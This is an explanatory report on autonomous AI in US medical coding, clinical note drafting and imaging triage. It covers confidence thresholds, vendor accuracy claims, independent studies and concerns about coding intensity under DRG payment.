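# Autonomous AI in medical coding, clinical notes and imaging triage: what the early deployments show

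## From patient visit to bill and scan report: the work being automated

Almost every visit to a hospital or clinic produces a written record and a set of bills. Many visits also produce a scan that needs a written report. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but software now does part of it. It drafts the clinical note from a recording of the consultation, translates the note into billing codes, moves urgent-looking scans up the radiologist's queue and, in a few places, reports a scan as normal without a radiologist looking at it.

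How much a person still checks varies widely between these jobs, and between hospitals doing the same job. This report therefore calls a system *autonomous* on a case only if its output takes effect without a person reviewing it first. A program that sends out the bill for a single visit without review is autonomous for that visit, while a program that codes ten thousand visits a day is not autonomous if a human coder approves each one.

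### One visit, two chains of work

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old man arrives at an American emergency department with a fever, a cough and pain when he breathes in. A physician questions and examines him and orders a chest X-ray. Two processes then run in parallel, one ending in payment and the other in treatment.

The payment chain starts with the clinical note. The physician takes brief notes during the visit and later expands them into a summary of the complaint, the examination, the likely diagnosis and what she did about it. Clinicians resent the time this takes. The average American clinician works 57 hours a week, seven of them on administrative tasks, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and research for the US Congress. An AI scribe is software that records the consultation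 and drafts the note for the clinician to review and sign.

The next step is medical coding, the translation of the record into standard codes for billing and statistics. A coder, who has usually never met the patient, reads the note and other documents and picks codes from two sets. ICD-10 covers diagnoses; pneumonia with no identified organism is J18.9. CPT (Current Procedural Terminology) covers physicians' services and procedures in the United States; a chest X-ray with two views is 71046, and the emergency physician's work gets a separate code at one of five levels. The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes CPT, counted more than 11,000 codes in use as of its 2025 update. TechTarget's *AMA releases CPT 2026 code set, adds codes for health AI* lists 418 changes for 2026: 288 new codes, 84 deletions and 46 revisions. Because of such changes, a coder or program that relies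 on last year's codes can miscode an identical visit this year.

The codes go onto a claim, which the hospital sends to the payer, the insurer or public programme that pays the claim, reduces it or denies it. Payment works differently if the man is ill enough to be admitted. Medicare, the federal programme for older Americans, and many other payers sort the whole inpatient stay into one diagnosis-related group (DRG), which sets the hospital's payment. Recorded complications can move the stay into a higher tier, and one extra diagnosis on the chart can be enough. In TechTarget's *Amid staffing shortages, AI becomes medical coding's backup hire*, Tami McMasters Gomez, who runs the department responsible for coding at UC Davis Health in California, said one missed or wrong inpatient diagnosis could make a $40,000 difference.

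Meanwhile the X-ray has gone to the hospital's image archive, known as PACS (picture archiving and communication system), and on to the reporting software. According to Physics World, a radiologist then usually reviews the image together with the clinical information and writes a report, which guides treatment. The scan waits in a queue, called the reading list or worklist, until the radiologist reaches it. Departments already sort this queue by clinical priority, but an urgent finding that nobody expected can go unrecognised until someone opens the scan. SimonMed, an American chain of imaging centres, gives this risk as its reason for buying triage software (company release, *SimonMed Announces Landmark Deployment of a2z Radiology AI's Foundation Model*, Business News This Week). The radiologist reports a patch of fluid-filled lung in the man with the cough, and the physician starts antibiotics.

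The two chains also connect. Reading the X-ray is a billable service, so the radiologist's report goes to a coder too, and its finding supports the pneumonia code on the physician's claim. Mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. If a scribe's draft includes a condition the patient does not have and the physician signs it, a coder can do the job correctly and still code that condition, because the record is false.

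### Counting right and wrong answers

Studies of imaging software report their results in a few standard measures. The table below shows how these measures differ, using invented counts for 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 200 are actually abnormal.

| | Scan is abnormal | Scan is normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks it abnormal | 190 | 80 | 270 |
| Software marks it normal | 10 | 720 | 730 |
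| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the software marks abnormal, which is 190 of 200, or 95%. Specificity is the share of normal scans that it marks normal, which is 720 of 800, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of the software's "abnormal" answers that are right, which is 190 of 270, or about 70%. The negative predictive value is the share of its "normal" answers that are right, which is 720 of 730, or 98.6%.

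Predictive values depend heavily on how common abnormal scans are among the patients being tested. Suppose the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, moves to a clinic that X-rays healthy employees, where only 20 scans in 1,000 are abnormal. It catches 19 of them, misses one, and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 normal scans. Because abnormal scans are rarer, the positive predictive value falls to 19 of 117, about 16%, while the negative predictive value rises to 882 of 883, or 99.9%. A program that called every scan in that clinic normal would have a negative predictive value of 98% and a sensitivity of zero.

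If the software reports normal scans by itself, the ten missed scans in the table are the danger, because a person may never look at them. If it only reorders the queue, the 80 false alarms also matter, because each one delays another patient.

Judging any of these outputs requires an answer key, a standard for marking them right or wrong. It may be a written rule, the agreement of several experts or the patient's later outcome, and the choice can change the score. Coding vendors often give only a single accuracy figure. GAO reports one developer's claim of more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital health system, but warns that the accuracy of such tools is hard to verify. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't distinguish between codes left out, which cost the hospital money, and codes wrongly added, which cost the payer.

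### Four degrees of oversight

In the lightest use of software, the program makes a suggestion and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Computer-assisted coding has worked roughly like this since the early 2000s. The program reads the record and proposes codes, and the coder decides which of them go on the claim.

AI scribes work by drafting, which means the software writes the complete document and a person signs it. The clinician is still responsible for every line, but signing the draft unchanged takes less effort than correcting it. Radiology has begun to use drafting too. A team at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois put a generative model into live use to draft X-ray reports, and according to Physics World, documentation efficiency rose by 15.5% on average while diagnostic accuracy was maintained. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging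 Technology News, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave this designation to Aidoc's First Read, a commercial product that drafts chest X-ray reports. The designation gives a company closer and faster dealings with the regulator but does not clear the product for sale.

Imaging triage software examines each new scan for signs of urgent disease and flags suspicious ones so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Radiologists still read every scan on the list, but one that the software fails to flag may wait longer. *AZmed Connects X-ray AI Findings to Coordinated Care Through RapidAI* (2026), another company release, published in Business News This Week, describes AZmed's AZchest, which detects five findings on chest X-rays but has triage and notification for only two of them, pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid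 in the same space). Triage is hard to fit into the definition of autonomy because nobody approves the new order before it takes effect, but the software cannot settle the diagnosis.

Some products work at more than one of these degrees. NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early* describes one at Kettering General Hospital in England, where the radiology team assesses each scan after the AI has analysed it and can also use the AI's output to put the most urgent-looking scans first.

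At the most automated end, the software finishes the case alone, which in coding means that some charts go straight to billing with no coder involved. UC Davis Health has introduced autonomous coding for radiology, where mammograms, MRIs and CT scans are numerous and similar, and coding them often takes the equivalent of 12 to 15 full-time staff. Gomez told TechTarget that she was not confident the software could code inpatient stays properly. She also insisted on a "human in the loop", by which she seems to mean quality checks and audits. But an audit happens after the work is finished, so a chart billed without review still counts as autonomous even if an auditor checks it a month later.

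In imaging, the best-known example is ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, since bought by the imaging-software firm Sectra. According to Sectra's sales page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the product reports and signs off adult chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, without a radiologist reading them, and sends the rest to the worklist in order of priority. Few sites have been announced. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* names a polyclinic in Kaunas that uses it for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers, and in June 2025 Oxipit announced a pilot with the Vestre Viken health trust in Norway to evaluate it. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for its mammogram software in *Vara Receives World-First CE Certification for Autonomous AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. The certificate allows the software to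 report clearly normal screening examinations without a radiologist, but Vara acknowledges that whether any country's screening programme uses it that way depends on national guidelines.

Only some coding and a little imaging are fully automated. AI scribes, as GAO describes them, only draft notes, and triage tools only prioritize scans in the queue.

The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, defines "autonomous" differently from this report. It sorts AI used in medical services, which excludes billing software, into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, mainly by what the software produces. Software counts as autonomous if it derives its measurements and generates a clinically meaningful interpretation without a physician's concurrent involvement. The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, a physician must still decide whether to implement or reject the recommendation,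 so the scale used in this report would class the product as only making suggestions. At Level II, the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a physician intervenes.

### How widely hospitals use these tools

The most recent official description of coding software is in GAO's July 2026 briefing. Tools that suggest codes for human coders to review are "already in widespread use", according to GAO. Tools that assign codes autonomously are newer, and GAO says they may make coders faster or replace them entirely. GAO gives no count for either statement and notes that the briefing is not an audit product.

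The briefing cites one adoption figure, a rise from 21% to 28% between 2024 and 2026 in the share of surveyed clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding. The figure comes from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed only physicians, 1,183 of them in 2024 and 1,342 on this question in 2026. It is a limited guide to coding because the survey item covers "documentation of billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes", so a physician with an AI scribe and one with a coding assistant would give the same answer. A separate item on discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, which rose from 20% to 30%, probably includes some scribe users as well. The answers are self-reported, and a doctor may not know what software the billing office runs. The AMA also cautions against strict comparison between survey years, because it changed the questionnaire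 and, in 2026, began to include partial responses. Some growth is still likely, since nearly every use on the list went up.

An older survey asked the institutions instead. In autumn 2024, Poon, Lemak and colleagues sent the survey for *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025) to the 67 non-profit American health systems in the Scottsdale Institute, a membership group concerned with information technology. Forty-three completed it, though some skipped questions.

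| Stage in autumn 2024 | Medical coding | AI scribes | Imaging and radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activity | 7 (17%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (5%) |
| Developing or piloting | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) | 2 (5%) |
| Deployed in limited areas | 9 (21%) | 20 (47%) | 21 (50%) |
| Deployed fully | 10 (24%) | 6 (14%) | 17 (40%) |

These counts are two years old and come from a small group of mostly large systems, and the scribe column in particular has surely changed since. The last three rows add up to 35 of 42 systems, or 83%, testing or deploying AI for medical coding, but this figure doesn't show how many let software code unsupervised. Sixteen of the 35 were still in development or a pilot. The ten with full deployment may still have had a coder approving each code the tool proposed, because the stages in the table track only how far a tool had spread through the organisation.

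## How software assigns billing codes without a human coder

An autonomous coding system either sends a chart's codes straight to billing or passes the chart to a human coder. Vendors call the share that goes straight to billing the direct-to-bill rate, or coverage. People in the trade have also used the word "autonomous" more loosely. Rachetta (2024), in *What is autonomous coding, and why is it so important*, describes an organisation that taught its emergency-department coders not to review the software's codes if they met certain criteria. The coders still opened every record and clicked "accept". Rachetta, who markets coding software for the American company Solventum, doubts that this technology deserved to be called autonomous. In practice, though, nobody checked the codes that met the criteria before the bills went out.

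### From chart to claim

Products arrange the work differently, but most follow roughly the same steps. The chart for the chest X-ray of the man with the cough is a simple example.

The software first gathers the documents, which for an X-ray are the physician's order, giving the reason for the exam, and the radiologist's report. *Building the Foundation for Success* (Buck, 2026) explains that an autonomous system codes from the final report alone, so the reason for the exam must also appear there. Medicare requires that reason to be a sign, a symptom or a known diagnosis, so an order to "rule out pneumonia" isn't enough. Buck works for a coding vendor, Maverick Medical AI, but her best example comes from her time as a consultant. Medicare had audited an imaging centre and denied 60% of the claims it checked, then put all of the centre's claims under review before payment. The radiologists'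 reports were fine, but the physicians' orders had left out the symptoms.

Next the software extracts the facts that matter for billing: the reason for the exam (fever and cough), the number of views (two), and the finding (fluid-filled lung on the right). It has to separate these from conditions the report rules out, as in "no pleural effusion", and from past illnesses. It then proposes codes, here 71046 for the exam and J18.9 for pneumonia.

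The software then applies the coding rules. US rules for outpatient visits prohibit coding a diagnosis the physician only suspects. If the radiologist wrote "probable pneumonia", the software must replace the pneumonia code, J18.9, with codes for cough and fever. For inpatient stays, a diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge is coded as if it were established. Other rules come from particular payers, states or hospitals. According to Solventum's results page, *Real volume. Real value*, its autonomous pipeline includes 200 such checks, called edits.

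The software then calculates a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the proposed codes are to be right. Jay Aslam, chief data science officer of the coding company CodaMetrix, told ACP Hospitalist in *A job for AI* (2023) that his team's software could at first narrow the likely codes for a given doctor doing a given procedure to five. Later it could narrow them to three and eventually, for some cases, to a single code with high confidence.

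The last step compares the score with a confidence threshold. Charts above the threshold go to billing unless essential information is missing, and the rest go to a coder. There are usually other checks as well. Rachetta argues that a hospital should also be able to choose which kinds of chart may skip review, hold back a percentage of the qualifying charts for a quality check, and add its own reasons for stopping a chart. Solventum reports that the whole process takes a median of 8.2 seconds for a hospital chart.

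### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

Products differ most in how they get from the text to the proposed codes. In the oldest design, specialists in language and coding write rules that specify which phrases, in which part of a note, support which code. Nym, a company whose software codes emergency visits among other work, calls its technology rules-based and contrasts it with "black-box AI". Every code comes with an audit trail that links it to a passage in the chart and to the guideline behind it. When a guideline changes, someone can edit the rule. But a rule can handle only wording that its writers foresaw, so a chart with unusual wording goes to a human coder. Nym advertises that 70% of encounters go straight to billing.

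A trained classifier learns the connection between text and codes from old charts and the codes that human coders gave them. Buck says this takes hundreds of thousands of charts, preferably millions, and Solventum says it trained its models on more than 17 million encounters. The classifier handles varied wording better, but it also learns the old coders' mistakes. For example, Buck says, if coders used to find the reason for an exam by searching other records, the training data pair reports with codes that nothing in the reports supports, and the software learns a false pattern. Omissions carry over too. The Danish company Corti (2026), which sells a rival design and so has a reason to stress the point, says it found three times as many suicide attempts in Danish patient records as coders had recorded. A classifier trained on those codes would presumably have learned to miss suicide attempts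 too.

Classifiers also perform worse on records unlike those they were built for. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) tested PLM-ICD, a leading classifier built for inpatient records, on outpatient notes, which are shorter and more fragmentary. Its performance dropped substantially, and it did worse than Mistral Large, a general-purpose language model with no special training for the task. Yearly changes to CPT cause a related problem because older training data contain no examples of the new codes.

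Large language models, the third design, generate codes from the text much as a chatbot generates an answer. Developers rarely use them as is. AKASA, a California company that works on inpatient coding, trains a separate version of its model for each health system. Corti splits the job into stages modelled on a coder's routine: finding the evidence, working down through the hierarchy of codes, checking the guidelines and resolving ambiguities. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ProFees, a language-model system that an Oracle team has put into production for the codes that set the level of a physician's visit. These models need fewer examples and can take in a guideline as text. But they can produce a code that looks right and has no basis in the chart, so they depend more on the rule checks and the confidence score to catch errors.

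Many products now combine these designs. "Neuro-symbolic" coding, for instance, joins a learned model to explicit rules. Pennic (2026), in *XpertDox Raises $20M to Scale Neuro-Symbolic AI Medical Coding*, reports one such vendor's claim that more than 91% of its coding is "touchless". That figure is a coverage rate, which a vendor can raise with any of these designs by lowering the threshold.

### What the threshold does to errors

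Suppose a hospital has N visits to code. The software finishes a share c of them alone and gets a share r of those wrong. People code the rest and get a share h of them wrong. The total number of wrongly coded visits is then

N[cr + (1 − c)h].

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 visits, of which 6,000 are simple, 2,000 are moderately complex and 2,000 are hard. Its coders get 2% of the simple visits wrong, 5% of the moderately complex ones and 14% of the hard ones, for a total of 500 errors, or 5% overall. The software gets 1% of the simple visits and 7% of the moderately complex ones wrong. With a high confidence threshold, it finishes only the simple visits without a human coder, and with a lower one it also finishes the moderately complex visits.

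| | Coders only | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Software's error rate (r) | – | 1% | 2.5% |
| Coders' error rate (h) | 5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Errors by software | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Errors by coders | 500 | 380 | 280 |
| Total errors | 500 | 440 | 480 |

The coders' error rate nearly triples from left to right, even though no coder has become worse, because the software codes the easy visits and leaves the rest to the coders. A manager who assumed h would stay at 5% would predict 260 errors at the high threshold and 300 at the lower one, and both predictions would be far off.

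The software's average error rate also makes lowering the threshold look safer than it is. At the lower threshold that rate is 2.5%, half of the coders' original 5%, but the hospital ends up with 40 more errors than at the high threshold, because the software makes 140 mistakes on the 2,000 middling visits where the coders would have made 100. The decision therefore depends more on how the software and the coders would each do on those additional visits than on the software's average. The manager might still choose the lower threshold, because 40 more errors could be acceptable in exchange for coding 2,000 fewer charts by hand.

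In a real hospital, h could also change for other reasons. Coders with fewer charts and less overtime may code each chart more carefully. On the other hand, Gomez told TechTarget that the radiology coding UC Davis Health is automating is entry-level work, and new coders may need it to learn. The formula also gives every error the same weight, which is reasonable for similar X-rays but much less so for inpatient stays.

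### Why radiology came first and inpatient stays are harder

The buyer's guide publisher Elion says that autonomous coding began with specialties whose codes are simple and well defined, such as radiology and laboratory work. A radiology case usually has one order and one report, and the report follows a template. Buck's list of what the template should include resembles a list of the software's inputs: the reason for the exam, its title, the number of views, any contrast material, and the radiologist's conclusion. CodaMetrix sold a radiology product first, and Aslam says that the software may reach high confidence more easily in specialties built around procedures. Radiology also has a large volume of cases, and a coding mistake on one X-ray costs little.

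Emergency visits were also automated early. The patient usually leaves within a day, so the record is short. But an emergency note can cover any complaint, and the choice among the five billing levels depends on how complicated the physician's decisions were. Research teams have tried to train models to make that judgement. ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence for Medical Billing* describes a model from the Mayo Clinic that predicts the billing level of emergency encounters. Its developers found that it relied on the features they expected, and they took this as validation.

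Coding an inpatient stay takes much more reading. AKASA says a typical stay has 60 documents and 50,000 words, with about 150,000 possible codes, according to TechTarget's *AKASA launches AI for autonomous mid-cycle coding*. Coding one encounter can take up to an hour, according to Cleveland Clinic's *AI Tools Boost Efficiency*. TechTarget also cites slower benchmarks from MedCodex Health, in which coders finish four to six complex inpatient cases a day. That works out to 80 to 120 minutes per case over an eight-hour day.

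The length makes coding difficult, and so does choosing the principal diagnosis, the condition chiefly responsible for the admission. A patient who arrives with pneumonia and heart failure may have two candidates. The coder also has to mark whether each condition was present on admission or arose in the hospital, which can affect both payment and the hospital's quality scores. All of this helps determine the DRG. Gomez's reasons for doubting inpatient software included the money that depends on the DRG and the range of cases, from a routine hip replacement to a trauma patient with several operations.

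### What vendors and hospitals report

Solventum publishes more detail than most vendors, reporting the visits that qualified for automation separately from those the software finished without a coder. The figures below come from its customers in early 2026, and Solventum uses them to sell the product.

| Setting | Qualified | Finished without a coder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, heart tests and laboratory | over 91% | up to 74% | 95% |
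| Same-day surgery | up to 86% | 86% | 95% |
| Emergency department | up to 63% | not given | 95% |
| Physicians' services | 83% | 75% | at least 95% |

The two coverage figures in the first row differ by about 17 points. Solventum doesn't explain the gap, but the controls Rachetta recommends would produce one, because a hospital that holds back some qualifying charts for review finishes fewer automatically. The headline figures are also somewhat generous, since only three of the twelve categories listed for the first customer reach 91%. Screening mammography is at 98%, while mixed heart tests are at 43%. In the emergency department, both listed categories are at 50%.

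The accuracy column hardly varies from 95%, which Rachetta also gives as the industry standard for human coders. If hospitals set their thresholds to meet that standard, accuracy will be about the same everywhere, and harder work will have lower coverage. That would explain why emergency visits lag so far behind mammograms in coverage but not in accuracy.

Solventum also does not define the 95%. It could be the share of individual codes that are correct, or the share of visits with every code correct, which would be a much stronger result. If it is the share of codes, and errors are unrelated, about 81% of visits with four codes would be entirely correct, and about 36% of longer inpatient stays with 20 codes would be.

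UC Davis Health has described its experience but has not published error rates. Gomez told TechTarget that two or three years ago it could take a year or more to prepare data and teach the software to reach "an accuracy threshold of 60%", and her team still had to stop the other 40% of cases. She seems to mean that the software could code 60% of cases without a human coder. Set-up with one recent vendor took seven to ten business days. She also warned that in states with lower wages, such as Arkansas or Missouri, the software may cost more than the coders it replaces.

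It is harder to tell how much of the hospital's coding runs without review. Arintra (2026), which sells what it calls an autonomous coding platform, names UC Davis Health as a customer and quotes Gomez in its funding announcement. She praises the audit trail because it lets coders "validate decisions efficiently and confidently". Validating decisions involves reviewing them, so at least part of the work on the platform appears to be assisted coding.

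The most quoted denial figures come from Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), a 576-bed teaching hospital in Portland that uses CodaMetrix for radiology. DistilINFO's *Transforming Hospital Coding with AI* reports that the software automated 92% of radiology coding. Payers denied 0.33% of the automated cases for coding reasons, compared with 1.09% of the manually coded ones. DistilINFO's account is secondhand. Gamble (2025), in *OHSU Transforms Medical Coding with AI, Boosting Efficiency and Revenue*, credits Healthcare IT News for the same results, and the story's named source is OHSU's director of revenue cycle, who chose the product.

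A 70% drop in denials may not show that the software codes better than people do. If the manual cases are the ones the software left to the coders, they were harder to begin with. In the invented hospital above, the high threshold gives the software an error rate of 1% and the coders 9.5%, more than nine times as high. On the simple visits, where the two can be compared, the coders' error rate is only twice the software's. With the lower threshold, the coders' overall error rate is still more than five times the software's, even though the software does worse than the coders on a quarter of the visits it finishes. A better test for OHSU would be to compare the denial rate for all radiology cases before and after the launch. Even then, denials are an incomplete measure, since a payer can pay a wrong claim without noticing the error.

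The workload of OHSU's coders fell by nearly 28%, much less than the 92%, because radiology is only part of what they code. The director said the software freed her team for more complex work, and she assured them that no jobs would be cut. The coders were reluctant at first, after a poor experience with computer-assisted coding.

Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, was an early adopter in emergency medicine. Nym announced the deployment of its software to all nine of Geisinger's emergency departments (Nym, 2020), though the vendor's later case study, *Automating Medical Coding Across all ED locations for a Regional Health System*, gives the number as nine in one place and eight in another. According to the case study, Nym first tested the software on historical charts. During a shadow period that followed, Nym and Geisinger's coders both coded the day's charts and compared the results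 every week, and Nym adjusted its settings. Geisinger switched the software on once it had reached 96% accuracy and a turnaround under 12 hours. From then on, finished charts went straight to billing and Nym sent the others back for manual coding.

This is a sensible way to introduce such a system, and other hospitals could copy it, but the reported results are limited. Nym reports more than 96% accuracy, the level required before launch, presumably measured by agreement with Geisinger's own coders. It also reports denials below 0.1% but doesn't say what share of charts the software finished. That denial rate would be less impressive if the software finished only the easiest half of the charts than if it finished nearly all of them.

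Nym claims to save Inova, a health system in Virginia, $1.3 million a year in emergency coding costs. It also claims a 10% rise in average revenue per emergency visit, which raises the question of whether the codes inflate payment. The unnamed developer whose accuracy claim GAO reports also claimed to have cut emergency coding costs by more than $1 million a year, and may well have been describing the same deployment.

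Several hospitals report that coverage, the share of cases the software codes without a human, grew after launch. When Mount Sinai in New York began automating pathology coding with CodaMetrix in January 2022, the software finished only 15% to 20% of cases, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *From Pilot to Scale Mount Sinai Leverages Autonomous Medical Coding*. CodaMetrix reports that radiology coverage at the University of Miami's health system rose from 61% in early 2023 to 88% two years later. The health system's team and CodaMetrix's met every other week to find more kinds of cases the software could code, and CodaMetrix's own quality staff validated each addition. In its case study of CU Medicine in Colorado, the company reports 92% coverage for radiology.

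At UMass, automated coding covers 86% of radiology, but HFMA, the association of healthcare finance managers, reports that about 70% of the department's coding was already automated before it adopted AI. The AI therefore accounts for roughly 16 percentage points. Other vendors' figures may also include older automation, and few vendors report how much coding was automated beforehand.

These accounts agree that software can finish most routine radiology coding, and I see no reason to doubt this, since hospitals keep extending its use. But nearly all the accuracy figures come from companies that sell the software or hospitals that bought it. GAO found few independent studies of accuracy. LA Times Studios' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management*, a September 2026 article about software agents that run a clinic's billing, reports that no peer-reviewed study has measured how these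 agents affect the accuracy of claims.

### AKASA's launch of unreviewed inpatient coding

On 2 October 2026, AKASA (2026) announced a platform that codes inpatient stays without human involvement. *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the platform finishes coding a stay within 90 seconds of discharge, while a coder would need 30 to 60 minutes and may not start for days. (CDI is the work of finding gaps in the clinical record and asking physicians to fill them.) AKASA says the product is meant for severely ill patients in all specialties.

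This is a large step for the company. Its earlier product, Coding Collaborator, also coded the whole stay, but a coder then edited, approved and submitted the result. As late as April 2026, *AKASA Mid-Cycle Optimization Suite 2026* (Northrup and Partridge, 2026), a product review from the research firm KLAS, described AKASA's suite as "human-in-the-loop". The company's models now process about one in ten American inpatient discharges, but that figure covers its whole business, not just the stays that software codes alone.

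AKASA supports the launch with what it describes as a blinded third-party comparison, using the kinds of stay that make up 65% to 85% of a hospital's inpatient volume. The software matched or beat expert coders at assigning the DRG, choosing the principal diagnosis, capturing conditions that count towards quality scores, and identifying whether each condition was present on admission. If this result holds up, it is important because these judgements make inpatient coding hard. Blinding also removes one obvious source of bias.

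But TechTarget's report of the launch omits the evaluator's name, the number of charts and the scores. Without an error rate, "matched or exceeded" could mean that both performances were good or that both were mediocre. The claim doesn't cover the remaining 15% to 35% of stays, which probably include many of the transplants and multiple operations that worried Gomez. Average accuracy also doesn't show the direction of errors. Two coders can be equally accurate on the DRG while one errs in both directions and the other errs mostly upward, a difference worth a lot of money to a payer. The evaluation compares performance on test cases and doesn't include a coverage rate from a working hospital, a denial rate or later audit findings.

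AKASA's history is a reason for some caution. In August 2021 the company announced, in *New AI Approach Exceeds Performance of Traditional Models*, that its software had surpassed professional coders on inpatient notes. It did not offer to code stays without review until five years later, so beating coders in a study was evidently not enough to justify removing the review.

Solventum is approaching inpatient coding more slowly. It lists the product as "coming soon" and plans to start with common, uncomplicated stays. In an initial assessment with customers, 95% of the DRGs in scope qualified for automation, but Solventum chose which DRGs to include. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August to defend hospitals' use of AI in coding, calls human validation "essential". TechTarget observes that AKASA and similar vendors still use human experts to catch errors,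 which leaves some doubt about how many stays will be billed without human review.

### Studies from outside the vendors

"Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders", a 2024 paper in *NEJM AI*, reports the best-known academic result on AI coding. It found that general-purpose models did poorly when they had to supply codes from memory. Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai, who worked on the paper, later said that even the most advanced AI could produce wrong and sometimes nonsensical codes "when left to guess". People still cite the paper as evidence against AI coding, but it tested the models of that time, and no serious product now relies on a model's memory for codes.

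Klang's group later tested a remedy, described in Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*. The researchers gave nine language models physicians' notes from 500 emergency visits. Each model first described the main diagnosis in plain words. A search program then found the ten most similar diagnosis descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, along with how often each occurred. The model used this list to choose the final description and code. Emergency physicians and two separate AI systems judged the results without knowing whether a code came from a model or a clinician.

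Letting models look up ICD codes improved every model tested, and in many cases the reviewers preferred the models' codes to the physicians' own. AJMC's *Simple Retrieval Step Boosts AI Accuracy in Assigning ICD Codes* (2025) notes that small open-source models did nearly as well as large commercial ones. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from asking models to recall thousands of arbitrary codes, a problem that a fairly simple lookup removed.

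The study doesn't show that software can bill autonomously, though. It covered only the primary diagnosis code for each visit, not secondary diagnoses or procedures, and only patients who went home from the emergency department. It compared the method with the treating physicians, who have other work to do and aren't professional coders. The researchers propose using the method to support human oversight by suggesting codes or flagging errors before billing.

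A second study looked at procedure codes. Hossam Zaki, a medical student at Brown University, and his colleagues trained XLNet, an open-source language model, on interventional radiology reports from MIMIC-IV, a large research database of real hospital records. In interventional radiology, doctors treat patients through thin tubes guided by imaging. Morton writes in *LLM predicts CPT codes from interventional radiology notes* that the model had an F1 score of 0.84 on 1,590 reports of embolization (deliberately blocking a blood vessel) with 17 possible codes, and 0.85 on a set of 5,590 reports with 42 possible codes.

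The F1 score is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, calculated here over codes instead of scans, so a low value for either one lowers the score. A score of 0.85 is good for such untidy reports, where one operation may need several codes, but it implies many wrong or missing codes. The model did worst on some catheter-placement codes, which depend on exactly how far into the arteries the catheter went. Zaki's group thought such a model should first double-check codes that people have assigned, then propose codes for people to confirm, and only then be considered for unsupervised use.

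Vendors advertise accuracy of 95% or 96%, which is higher than results like this one, but they measure it differently. The researchers scored their model on every report in the test set, while a deployed system passes difficult charts to a coder and its vendor reports accuracy on the rest. The vendor's figure would fall if its software had to code every chart. The interventional radiology model might also reach 95% if it could skip the reports it was unsure of, though Morton's account doesn't show how many it would have to skip.

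The newest academic work relies on artificial patient notes for both training and testing. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) trained Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, on notes written to follow coding policy. The model's F1 score for exact ICD-10 codes rose from 0.180 to 0.704. Its score for the broader category of diagnosis reached 0.864, so many of the remaining errors were wrong codes within the right category. When the model also had to point to the passage that supported each code, the exact-code score fell to 0.629. Artificial notes protect patients' privacy but leave out much of what makes real charts difficult, such as copied paragraphs, contradictions between doctors, and diagnoses that are implied but never stated outright.

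## Whether AI coding raises bills without more care

Vendors' accuracy figures don't show whether errors favour the hospital or the payer. American insurers now claim that hospitals' AI tools raise bills while patients get the same treatment as before. The industry calls this trend rising coding intensity, meaning that the codes on bills make patients look sicker. The cause could be innocent if patients really are sicker or hospitals are recording illnesses they used to leave out. It could also be upcoding, which is billing a more severe or costly code than the patient's condition or care supports.

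### How one diagnosis moves a stay into a higher tier

DRG rules divide many kinds of hospital stay into severity tiers. For example, the *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, puts major bowel operations in DRGs 329 to 331. A stay goes into DRG 329 if the chart includes a diagnosis from an official list of major complications and comorbidities (MCCs). If it has none of those but has one from a longer list of other complications and comorbidities (CCs), it goes into DRG 330. Otherwise it goes into DRG 331. Each DRG has a weight, and the hospital's payment is roughly its base rate multiplied by that weight. The table uses invented weights and an invented base rate of $12,000.

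| Tier | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| DRG 331: no CC or MCC | 1.5 | $18,000 |
| DRG 330: at least one CC | 2.5 | $30,000 |
| DRG 329: at least one MCC | 4.5 | $54,000 |

Suppose a surgeon removes part of a woman's colon, and her chart has no CC. A blood test the next morning shows that her haemoglobin has dropped, and the surgeon adds "acute blood loss anaemia" to the notes. That diagnosis, D62 in ICD-10, is a CC, so the payment rises from $18,000 to $30,000, even though her treatment may not have changed.

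A second CC would add nothing, because the tier depends on the most serious diagnosis, not the number of diagnoses. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a summary for the public, wrongly claims that "each secondary diagnosis allows the hospital to bill insurance companies more". Software that searches charts for more revenue will find it in those that are one diagnosis short of the next tier.

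Cheryl Ericson, a specialist in clinical documentation, corrects the same error in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a rebuttal written from the hospitals' side. She writes that about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes are CCs or MCCs. To qualify, a condition should lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75% of patients. The higher payment is meant to cover the extra care, so insurers complain that they are paying for the complication without seeing the care.

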